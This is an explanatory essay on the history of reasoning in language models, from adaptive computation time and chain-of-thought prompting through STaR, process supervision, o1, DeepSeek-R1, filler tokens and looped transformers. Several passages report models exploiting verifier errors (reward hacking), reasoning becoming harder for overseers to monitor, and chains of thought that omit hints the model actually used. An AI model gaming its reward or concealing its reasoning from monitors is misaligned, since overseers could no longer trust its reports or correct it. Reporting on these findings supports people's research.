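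The report also found that many recent models without special reasoning training write out steps by default, and that asking them to do so changed little. This would be expected if worked solutions have become common in training data. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 needed a prompt because people seldom show their working. Developers have since supplied a great deal of text that does show it, and he wrote that training on such text was already standard by 2023.

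OpenAI advises developers against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models, saying the models already reason internally. Users who want more reasoning usually change the effort setting instead of rewording the question.

The steps themselves still seem to matter. Woodruff and colleagues (2026) estimated that frontier models without any chain of thought succeed about half the time on problems that take roughly three minutes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), says that training models to produce a chain of thought improves their accuracy on reasoning tasks, although the text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model.

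Asking a reasoning model to explain its steps can therefore be a different kind of request from the one AI Dungeon players made. The model's hidden reasoning may already have determined the answer before the model writes the explanation that the user sees. In that case, the explanation comes too late to improve the answer, as it did when LaMDA wrote its reasoning after its answer in 2022.

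## 2022 to 2025: from prompted steps to trained reasoning

A prompt can get a model to write out its steps, but it doesn't change the model, so the steps don't improve with practice. In March 2022, two months after the chain-of-thought paper, Zelikman and colleagues used such a prompt to start a training process. In their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), the model learns from solutions it wrote itself.

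### Learning from solutions that worked

STaR needs many questions with known answers, but only about ten worked solutions. The procedure is a loop:

1. Put the worked solutions in the prompt.
2. Have the model write a solution and an answer to every training question.
3. Keep the solutions that reached the right answer.
4. Fine-tune the original model on them.
5. Return to the second step with the improved model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

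The loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right. For those questions, the researchers told the model the answer, asked it to write a solution leading there, and removed the hint before training, a method they called rationalization. Explanations written after the answer had done little for earlier models, but here the retrained model learns to write them before answering.

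The researchers tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, GPT-J got 36.6% right with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. With STaR, it got 68.8%, or 72.5% with rationalization. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, got 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone.

On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 3.1% to only 10.7%, mostly because GPT-J was a weak model. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of loop, without rationalization, to a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Writing one solution per problem, that model solved 45.7% with a prompt and 63.6% after the loop. It started far above GPT-J's final score and gained more from the training.

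### STaR's claim to be the origin

Of the candidates so far, STaR meets the most demanding definition of language-model reasoning. A general-purpose language model writes its own steps, and a correct answer makes it more likely to write similar steps again. Cobbe and colleagues had used correct answers only to train the verifier, and Wei and colleagues had not trained anything.

STaR is also close to reinforcement learning in a mathematical sense. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward R of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The change to the parameters that most quickly increases the expected total reward J is

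∇J = Σ E[ R · ∇ log p(r, a | x) ],

where x is a question, r and a are the solution and answer that the model writes, p is the probability it gives them, and the sum runs over the questions. Wrong attempts have R = 0 and drop out, which leaves fine-tuning on the correct ones. STaR only approximates this rule. For example, it uses the model's most likely solution to each question instead of a random sample.

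Zelikman and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, STaR was the first technique to let a pretrained large language model use its own language ability to improve itself repeatedly. They also named two precedents. In expert iteration (2017), a fast player learns to imitate a slower, stronger one and then helps to make it stronger. In February 2022, Polu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on mathematical proofs that it had found itself. Those proofs were in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every line, and the model had already had special training in mathematics. STaR's claim to be first is therefore fair for reasoning in ordinary language, but earlier work had already trained models repeatedly on their own results.

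A stronger objection is that STaR did not teach models to reason at length. On GSM8K, GPT-J's solutions had the same number of calculation steps as the human ones a little over half the time, and usually fewer otherwise. Sampling more varied solutions made the results worse, because more solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The method also needed a model that could already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic.

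STaR discards every wrong solution, but a later version, V-STaR, uses wrong solutions as well as right ones to train a verifier. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this improved accuracy on mathematics and programming tests by 4% to 17%.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a method that checks only answers will reward it. Uesato and colleagues give an example from their own version of STaR. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second step by saying there are "2 days in a day".

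Outcome supervision checks only the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K. Their outcome method was the STaR loop, and their simplest process method was fine-tuning on human-written solutions. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the most common answer was used as its final answer.

The two methods had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for the loop and 22.3% for training on human solutions, but they differed more in the quality of their reasoning. Among solutions that reached the right answer, raters found a mistake in 19.8% of those from the loop and 11.4% of those from the model trained on human solutions. The raters often disagreed, so these two figures are rough. The loop needed far less human-written text, only a few tokens per problem instead of hundreds.

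The researchers then trained verifiers. They trained one only on whether each solution's final answer was correct, but its scores matched human judgements of individual steps more often (85%) than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). They suspected that checking the steps was easier for the verifier than working out the answer. When they repeated the loop with solutions that this verifier rated highly, instead of all those with the correct answer, the share of correct answers reached through faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

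In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI made the same comparison with a stronger model and harder problems. They used MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and models based on GPT-4. They paid people to mark each step in a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

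In one of the problems, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, x. The steps lead from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to 5x = 6x − 14, and then to x = 14. The process verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution whose steps scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 would get 0.38 overall.

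When this verifier chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. With 100 solutions to choose from, it got 72.9% right on recent school and competition exams that the model could not have seen in training, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for a simple vote.

The two large verifiers had trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the type of supervision. The researchers therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, with labels from the large process verifier instead of people. Process supervision again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues think DeepMind found little difference because it had far fewer step labels. That fits their own result that a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

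None of this trained the model that wrote the solutions to reason better. The researchers called reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out. They did fine-tune the model once on its own correct solutions, which is one round of STaR's loop, but only to teach it to put each step on a new line. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), obscured this because it described the method as directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

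### How OpenAI got to o1

Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team that tried to get language models to solve high-school competition problems. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, published in August 2025, OpenAI made its main advance in 2023 by combining language models, reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering. The advance was first called "Q*" and later "Strawberry". TechCrunch notes that none of these techniques was new by itself. The article also says that the advance allowed OpenAI to introduce the chain of thought, but the chain of thought already existed at least a year earlier.

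Three of the researchers gave an account after the release, in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said o1 followed years of research, much of which had not worked. Lightman had helped build several special-purpose systems for mathematics. He became convinced when a model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them and began to write things like "Wait, this is wrong" before trying another approach. He had not expected this from a model that only predicts the next token.

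The team had discussed how to produce such backtracking. Brown says they eventually decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and the backtracking appeared without anyone designing it. The researchers were promoting a new product when they said this, but they also acknowledged earlier failures.

Brown's inspiration came from games. He had worked on poker, and he pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took about 30 seconds per move and played noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly. AlphaGo used the time for tree search, which explores possible continuations and does not carry over well to poker. Brown wanted a way to use extra time that would work on any problem. He called this "easy to say" and much harder to deliver, which is a reason not to give too much credit to the first person who proposed it.

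OpenAI also published a list of o1's contributors, which makes it possible to trace people from the earlier papers:

- Seven of the 12 authors of the verifier paper are on it. Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju are among the 21 "foundational contributors", Jerry Tworek was the overall leader, and Łukasz Kaiser and Mark Chen were also in the leadership. Mohammad Bavarian and Christopher Hesse had smaller or supporting roles.
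- Five of the ten authors of *Let's Verify Step by Step* are on it, including Lightman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever had also co-written the February 2022 paper on formal proofs.
- Francis Song, a foundational contributor, had worked on DeepMind's comparison of process and outcome supervision. Jonathan Uesato, its lead author, helped to evaluate o1's safety.
- Jason Wei came from the chain-of-thought paper and David Dohan from the scratchpad paper.

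The list includes nobody from Graves's 2016 paper, the 2017 paper on algebra problems or STaR. Kaiser is indirectly linked to Graves through the Universal Transformer paper. Song's DeepMind group had used STaR's method under another name, so at least one of o1's main contributors knew it well.

On this evidence, the verifier paper has the strongest connection to o1. Both projects took place at OpenAI, so some overlap was likely, but that would not explain why two of the paper's authors were foundational contributors to o1 and another led it. OpenAI also brought in Wei, Dohan and Song, who had experience of written reasoning, from Google or DeepMind. The list does not show which of their ideas the company used.

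Lilian Weng is also listed as one of the project's supporting leaders, which gives more weight to the statement in her 2025 review that o1 learned from problems whose solutions could be checked automatically.

### What OpenAI disclosed

When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, but did not publish the reward, the training problems, the algorithm or the model's size.

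In the announcement's best-known result, the full o1, which was not yet available to the public, solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, while GPT-4o solved 12%. The source of the 12% is unclear, because the detailed results give GPT-4o 9.3% for a single attempt and 13.4% for a vote over 64 attempts, but the improvement is very large on any of these figures.

OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples but hid the rest. It wanted to be able to monitor the chains of thought for signs of problems such as a model manipulating its user. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so it could not train the chain of thought to follow company policies. It did not want to show users the resulting unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage. Brown later compared the decision to keeping a model's parameters private.

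### DeepSeek's published recipe

DeepSeek published a full method four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which appeared in January and later in *Nature*, describes two models. For the first and simpler one, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a language model that had learned only to predict text, asked it to reason before answering, and trained it by reinforcement learning without first showing it human-written solutions. Human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them, and the researchers suspected that imitating such solutions would hold the model back.

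Simple rules set the reward. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran the model's code on test cases. The model got a further reward for placing its reasoning between the required markers, but the reasoning itself was not scored.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model write several responses to the same question and compares them with one another. Response i gets an "advantage" of

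Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the fraction problem above, and one of them finds the right answer, 14. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
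| 7 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| −14 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If all four responses also earn the format reward, every reward rises by the same amount and the advantages do not change. Training then makes the first response more likely and the other three less likely. To limit how far the model moves, training caps how much the objective can improve from a change in a response's probability and penalizes drift from an earlier version of the model.

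This is close to the STaR rule with A in place of R, except that wrong attempts now get a negative weight instead of being ignored. The size of each weight also depends on the difficulty of the question. If three of the four attempts had been right, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73.

The model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts succeed or all fail, because there is no difference in outcome to compare. DeepSeek reduced this problem by taking 16 attempts per question, which gives a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem a 56% chance of solving it at least once. The group average also replaces a second network, often as large as the model itself, that an older algorithm needed to predict rewards.

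Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with voting across 16 attempts. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward favoured length. It began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Part of the late improvement came from the researchers doubling the maximum response length after step 8,200, when both accuracy and length jumped.

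DeepSeek's phrase "pure reinforcement learning" describes only this stage of training. DeepSeek had already trained the underlying model on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have had some of these habits beforehand.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek built the second model, R1, in four stages to fix this:

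| Stage | Training | 2024 AIME score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable, conversational examples of reasoning | 59.0% |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| 3 | Fine-tuning on selected responses from the model, mixed with other kinds of task | 78.1% |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% |

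The third stage used about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). It resembles a single round of STaR, because the model trains on the best of its own output.

The later training stages left R1 only two points ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME and behind it on a Chinese olympiad test, with 78.8% against 88.1%. They helped much more on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to general requests, where the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. The simple reward for correct answers had therefore produced nearly all of R1's skill at competition mathematics, and the later stages made the model pleasant to use.

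### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards and tree search

DeepSeek did not use learned verifiers to train reasoning, whether they judged steps or answers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that in long training runs, models learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes (reward hacking), and that retraining the verifier to prevent this took substantial resources. The January 2025 version adds that a single step in general reasoning is hard to define and hard to check.

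This seems to conflict with Uesato and colleagues, whose models improved more when trained against a verifier than on final answers alone. The amount of training probably explains the difference. Uesato's group at DeepMind ran at most five rounds, whereas R1-Zero went through thousands of updates, which gave it far more opportunity to find solutions that fooled a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a mild form of the problem in 2021, when their system became less accurate when choosing among more than about 400 solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns against using step-level verifiers as the main reward, because models can exploit their systematic errors.

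DeepSeek also tried tree search of the kind AlphaGo used. According to the January version, text allows vastly more continuations than a board game. Limiting the search made the model settle for poor solutions, and it was difficult to train a network to judge which partial solutions were promising. DeepSeek concluded only that it had not got either approach to work at scale, not that either was hopeless.

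OpenAI may have used step-level rewards for o1, since several people who developed them also worked on that model. R1 shows only that a model can learn to reason at length without them. This slightly weakens the case for the verifier paper, despite its having the strongest personal links to o1, because its most distinctive part, the learned verifier, turned out to be unnecessary for training a reasoning model.

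### What each candidate contributed

R1 has all three components: variable computation, written steps and training that rewards correct answers. The table compares the five original candidates with R1. For the two oldest, "contributed" means only that they had the component first, because there is no evidence that DeepSeek drew on them.

| Candidate | Component | What R1's recipe keeps | What it leaves out |
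|---|---|---|---|
| Graves, 2016 | Variable computation | The aim of spending more steps on harder problems | The halting unit and the charge for time |
| Ling and colleagues, 2017 | Written steps | A solution in words before the answer | Imitation of human solutions as the main source of skill |
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | Reward for correct answers | Many attempts per problem and an automatic check of the final answer | The learned verifier |
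| Nye and colleagues, 2021 | Written steps, with variable computation through their length | A general model that uses its own text as working memory | Procedures designed by hand for each task |
| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | Written steps | Free-form reasoning in ordinary language | Worked examples in the prompt |

*DeepSeek-R1* cites Wei and colleagues' work on chain-of-thought prompting in its opening paragraph. It also reports that R1 writes fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, though it still sometimes writes more than it needs to on easy questions. R1 therefore largely achieves Graves's aim of matching computation to difficulty, but without his halting mechanism.

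None of the five used correct answers to train the model that writes the solutions. Nye and colleagues had proposed doing so in November 2021, and STaR did it four months later.

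## Whether the extra computation or the written steps do the work

DeepSeek-R1 computes for longer on hard problems and also writes down useful intermediate results, so its success does not show which of the two improves its answers. The case for dating language-model reasoning to 2016 depends on which it is. If a model would gain as much from extra steps without useful content, reasoning models do on a large scale what Graves's networks did on a small one, and ACT is a plausible ancestor. If the gain comes from the content of the steps, reasoning began with the written rationales of 2017.

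Several groups have tested this by giving a model blank steps, dots or other meaningless filler before it answers, to see whether extra computation improves its answers without written reasoning. The results have changed a good deal since 2019, partly because the models have changed.

### Blank steps in recurrent networks

In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) trained networks on computer-generated school mathematics, with 2 million examples of each type of question. Their recurrent networks read a question one character at a time and normally had to start answering as soon as it ended. The researchers inserted "thinking" steps, which had no input, between the question and the answer. The recurrent network with attention performed better when they increased the number of these steps from 0 to 16, though they give no figures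 for the gain.

Extra computation without written steps therefore helped, which supports 2016 as the starting date. But the networks did worse when adaptive computation time (ACT) set the number of steps than when the number was fixed, as Fojo and colleagues had found on simpler tasks.

Even with the extra steps, the networks were also still far from reasoning. The best recurrent network got 58% of new questions right, while a transformer without thinking steps got 76%. Neither had learned a reliable method even for addition, since both gave 6 as the sum of seven 1s. The transformer scored at least 90% on problems with only addition and subtraction, and on problems with only multiplication and division. Its accuracy fell to around 50% on problems that mixed all four operations with brackets, which require working out intermediate values. More thinking steps without output might have helped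 with that, or the networks might have needed a place to record those values.

### Dots in place of reasoning

The best-known test is the one Wei and colleagues ran in 2022 as part of their work on chain-of-thought prompting. Their prompt led the model to write a row of dots before its answer, with one dot for each character in the equation that solves the problem. Harder problems tend to have longer equations, so the model still got more computation when it needed more. These are the results for LaMDA:

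| Test | Direct answer | Dots first | Written steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 6.5% | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Simpler word problems (MAWPS) | 43.2% | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Joining the last letters of a name | 5.8% | 7.2% | 77.5% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 59.5% | 61.6% | 85.8% |

The dots made almost no difference, and Wei and colleagues concluded that variable computation alone does not explain why a chain of thought helps. Other early tests gave similar results. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) tried filler such as "a b c d e" and found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

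This result is weaker evidence against the 2016 claim than it looks, because the comparison was not quite fair. An equation such as 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 has about ten characters, while a worked solution often runs to several dozen tokens, so the dots probably allowed less computation than the sentences did. More importantly, the models had no practice in using the dots. In ordinary text, a row of dots rarely comes before something that takes a lot of working out, so training on such text does little to teach a model to use them for computation.

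### Training models to pause

In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal, Ji and colleagues gave models practice with a special "pause" token added to the vocabulary. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pauses at a random tenth of the positions. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, putting 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer and ignoring the model's output until the last pause.

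The larger model improved on eight of the nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and by 8 points on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the researchers introduced pauses only during fine-tuning, scores rose by smaller amounts on about five tasks and fell on GSM8K. Adding full stops to a model with no pause training had no effect, as in the earlier results.

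Blank tokens can help if a model learns early enough to use them. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary training strongly biases a model towards answering quickly, and that this bias is hard to undo later. But the gain was smallest on the task that most resembles what reasoning models do, and it disappeared with 50 blank tokens instead of 10. The researchers reported the better of the two settings for each task, which slightly overstates the gain. They also gave every question in a task the same number of blank tokens, so the extra computation did not adapt to difficulty.

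### When dots can replace a calculation

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for a problem on which dots would work as well as written steps. They trained a small transformer (four layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position sum to a multiple of 10. The list 05, 75, 22, 13 does, because the last three numbers give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 in the first position and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 in the second.

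One way to solve the task is to write out the sum of every pair and check whether a third item completes it. The model trained on 10 million examples, half with these sums written out and half with dots in their place. On lists of 12 items, it always answered correctly when given dots. A model trained to answer immediately got 66%, close to guessing, although it went through the data five times as often. On lists of six, both models could learn the task, so the dots helped only when the problem was too big to solve in one forward pass.

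This shows that meaningless tokens can replace a chain of thought, though the model needed very particular training. When it was trained on dots without the written sums, its accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. The researchers also tried training it on written solutions closer to how a person would work, in which the result of one check decides what to check next. In eight of nine runs, this training didn't help the model when it had only dots.

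The dots can divide the work because no pair's sum depends on any other pair's. One dot can compute 05 + 75 while another computes 75 + 22, and the next layer can look for the missing third item. If each step needs the result of the one before, the steps can't be split among the dots like this.

### Large models learn to use filler

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned in training. This explains why Wei's dots, which relied on prompting alone, failed, while Goyal's pauses and Pfau's dots worked, since those models had been trained to use them. Larger models could still learn to use such filler tokens without being trained specifically to do so, and some have.

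*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems that they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In some tests, the models first read filler, which was a count from 1 up to 300. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Nonsense Latin or repeating the question five times worked as well as counting. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. Some other models gained nothing, including GPT-4o on arithmetic. Filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse at arithmetic, although repeating the question helped.

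The six-point gain is real, but Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could reason in writing. Filler therefore closed only about an eighth of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing.

Filler sometimes has a much larger effect. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to find 3da − 79 from a set of small equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The model has to work out that da is 81 to get the answer, 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points. Greenblatt had found no clear benefit for the same model on arithmetic, so the size of the effect varies with the task.

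Because these models are open, the researchers could convert the hidden states at the filler positions into the nearest tokens, and they found the intermediate values there. When a model failed to add two facts, it had usually retrieved both but not computed their sum. The model's answers also depended on what it had computed at the filler positions. When the researchers copied the stored states at those positions from one problem into another with the same form but a different value for the middle unknown, the second problem's answer changed 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases it became exactly the first problem's answer.

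These experiments show that extra computation can help a language model even without written steps, contrary to the strong reading of Wei's result, but they don't show that it can replace those steps.

### What dots cannot do

There is a theoretical reason to expect a limit. In a transformer, a dot gets a full pass through the layers, and later dots can read what earlier ones have worked out. But information always moves upwards, from a lower layer to a higher one, and writing the next dot carries nothing back to the bottom. However many dots there are, no chain of dependent operations can be longer than the stack of layers. A written result does go back to the bottom, as a new input. Goyal and colleagues put the difference this way: with L layers and M extra tokens,

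longest chain with pauses ≈ L,  longest chain with written steps ≈ M × L.

Dots make the computation wider and written steps make it deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that written steps expand what a transformer can solve relies on this extra depth, as does a similar proof by Feng and colleagues from the same year. Suppose someone lists a long series of swaps among five cups and asks for the final order. A model that writes the order after each swap only has to do one easy step at a time. If standard conjectures are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the final order directly for lists of every length. Pfau and colleagues point out that adding dots does not change this, even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the length of the list. Dots probably do let a transformer solve more problems, but only ones whose parts it can work on in parallel.

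The networks in Graves's ACT were recurrent, so their extra steps were sequential. Saxton's blank steps, which improved results, were also sequential. Dots in a transformer add parallel computation, so their failure in 2022 was weak evidence against ACT. A better test is to run a transformer's hidden states through its layers again.

### Depth without words

Coconut, which researchers at Meta described in December 2024, is one such model. They began with written solutions and gradually replaced the steps with hidden states, which the model fed back into itself. On GSM8K, a version built on GPT-2 scored about 34%, compared with 43% for the same model with written steps and 17% with none, so the hidden states kept about two-thirds of the benefit of writing. On an artificial logic task that required searching through many possible links, the model scored 97% with hidden steps and 78% with written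 ones. These are the most favourable results for the idea that words are unnecessary, though Coconut still needed written solutions to learn from.

In February 2025, Geiping and colleagues took an approach closer to the Universal Transformer. Their 3.5-billion-parameter model repeats a block of layers before it produces each token, and the user can choose the number of repeats. More repeats improved its scores on reasoning tests, and this did not require training on worked solutions.

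Two much smaller systems from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (27 million parameters) and the Tiny Recursive Model (7 million), are even closer to Graves's work. Both solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes by repeatedly revising a hidden state, and both use a version of ACT's halting. In the Tiny Recursive Model, however, halting only saves training time, by letting the network move on from an example it has already solved. In testing, the network ran every step. Both systems show that a network can make a lot of progress on hard puzzles without using words, but neither is a language model, and each has to train on the kind of puzzle it will solve.

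Larger language models with repeated layers are usually called looped transformers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, surveyed them in September 2026:

| Model | Layers | How many times it uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) | A shared block between separate first and last layers | A learned router decides for each token |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B (October 2025) | 48 | Four, with a learned gate that can choose an earlier result |
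| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 22 | Always two |

Ouro's gate derives from the halting unit, but according to Raschka the published code runs all four rounds before picking a result, so the gate saves no computation. Nanbeige's developers found that a third round brought little improvement and made training slower and less stable. Looping saves memory for parameters, but 22 layers used twice take about as much computation as 44 separate ones. Mixture-of-Recursions did worse than an ordinary transformer at the smallest size tested but often did better at larger sizes, especially with a small training budget.

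Two or four rounds are also few compared with a written chain of thought. Running 22 layers twice gives 44 layers of computation for each token. Running them once per token while the model writes 1,000 tokens gives a chain of up to 22,000 layers. With so few rounds, looping improves a model for a given amount of memory, but most of the long reasoning still happens in the text.

ACT can therefore reasonably be called an ancestor of looped transformers, through the Universal Transformer. The case for calling it an ancestor of reasoning models is weaker. Graves was right that a network benefits from more sequential steps, and Coconut suggests that some of those steps could be hidden. But the models that made reasoning work at scale got their extra depth by writing out steps, and repeating a network's layers a handful of times is far from an adequate substitute.

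### Do widely used models reason in hidden states?

The leading candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information had reported that it used recurrent depth. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but stresses that OpenAI had not confirmed it. He quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would fit either a stack of layers used twice or an ordinary stack with up to twice as many layers.

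Either way, a factor of two could not replace a chain of thought thousands of tokens long. Raschka says Astra is still a reasoning model. There is no public evidence that any widely used model has replaced written reasoning with hidden steps, although outsiders cannot inspect the design of closed models.

The report caused concern because OpenAI had also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company attributed this to the model's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems "with fewer written steps". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said the decline came from the models becoming more intelligent, not from "architecture changes". This is plausible, since Greenblatt and Brauer's group found hidden calculation in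 models with no reported looping. But one would expect OpenAI to say this, and it doesn't rule out an architecture change in Astra.

### How much the text affects the answer

If models can do more without writing, the text of a reasoning trace might matter less than it did in 2022. One way to check is to forbid models from writing out their reasoning and measure how long a task, in human working time, they can complete half the time. Woodruff and colleagues put this at about three minutes for frontier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour.

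The second estimate is rough because it comes from 37 sets of problems, and the same post reports that Astra got at least 98% right on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. When a model solves nearly everything, the test can't show where it would start to fail. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), a less systematic comparison, had a similar result. It found Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that link several facts in a chain, with no reasoning in the output and a count of zero reasoning tokens. Some of the increase probably reflects better knowledge and arithmetic, but it is still a large change from models that needed written steps to solve simple arithmetic word problems.

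Researchers have also tested whether the written steps show what led to the answer, and often they do not. Brauer and colleagues review studies in which researchers planted a hint in a question and the model used it but left it out of the written steps. In some settings, reasoning models included the hint less than 20% of the time, though in others they did so much more often.

Such text can still affect the answer. A model can leave out the hint that influenced its answer and still need the arithmetic it wrote. One study in the same review fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on artificial tasks and found that its answers depended on the intermediate results it had written. The model could also learn to keep those results in special hidden tokens, so the results mattered more than the words around them.

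Brauer's group also used 500 sets of equations to compare calculation with filler dots and calculation with written steps. Given dots, DeepSeek V3 did roughly the same calculation as it would in one pass, but spread it across the dots. When it wrote its steps, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it down. The later values should have appeared much earlier if the model had worked out the whole answer before explaining it, so on these problems, at least, it was calculating as it wrote.

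Written reasoning probably matters most when a problem is too long for the model to solve without it. OpenAI's tests of Astra are consistent with this. The model had become better at controlling its written reasoning on simple tasks, where it may not need the text, but it still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require.

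## What the early ideas were waiting for

The main ideas in o1 were years old when OpenAI released it. Graves had published adaptive computation time (ACT) in March 2016, and Ling and colleagues had trained a network to write out solutions in 2017. The delay could have come from missing ideas, a lack of large pretrained models (models already trained on a great deal of general text), or weak training methods. The longest delay, from ACT to o1, was about 8.5 years. It divides into three periods, each of which seems to have had a different cause.

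| Stretch | Years | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| ACT (March 2016) to GPT-3 (May 2020) | 4.2 | A pretrained model good enough to benefit from its own steps |
| GPT-3 to the chain-of-thought paper (January 2022) | 1.7 | Systematic tests of what GPT-3 could already do |
| The chain-of-thought paper to o1-preview (September 2024) | 2.6 | Better base models, and reinforcement learning that kept working over long runs |

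### Steps that made the answers worse

The 2017 network was tiny. A standard LSTM of its size has about 640,000 parameters, not counting its vocabulary. Even with a generous allowance for the vocabulary, the total was probably in the low tens of millions, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

Writing a solution first did not help a model between these two sizes. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the competition problems that OpenAI later used to test its verifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on a large body of mathematics, then fine-tuned it both to answer directly and to write full solutions. It got 6.9% of the test problems right when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first.

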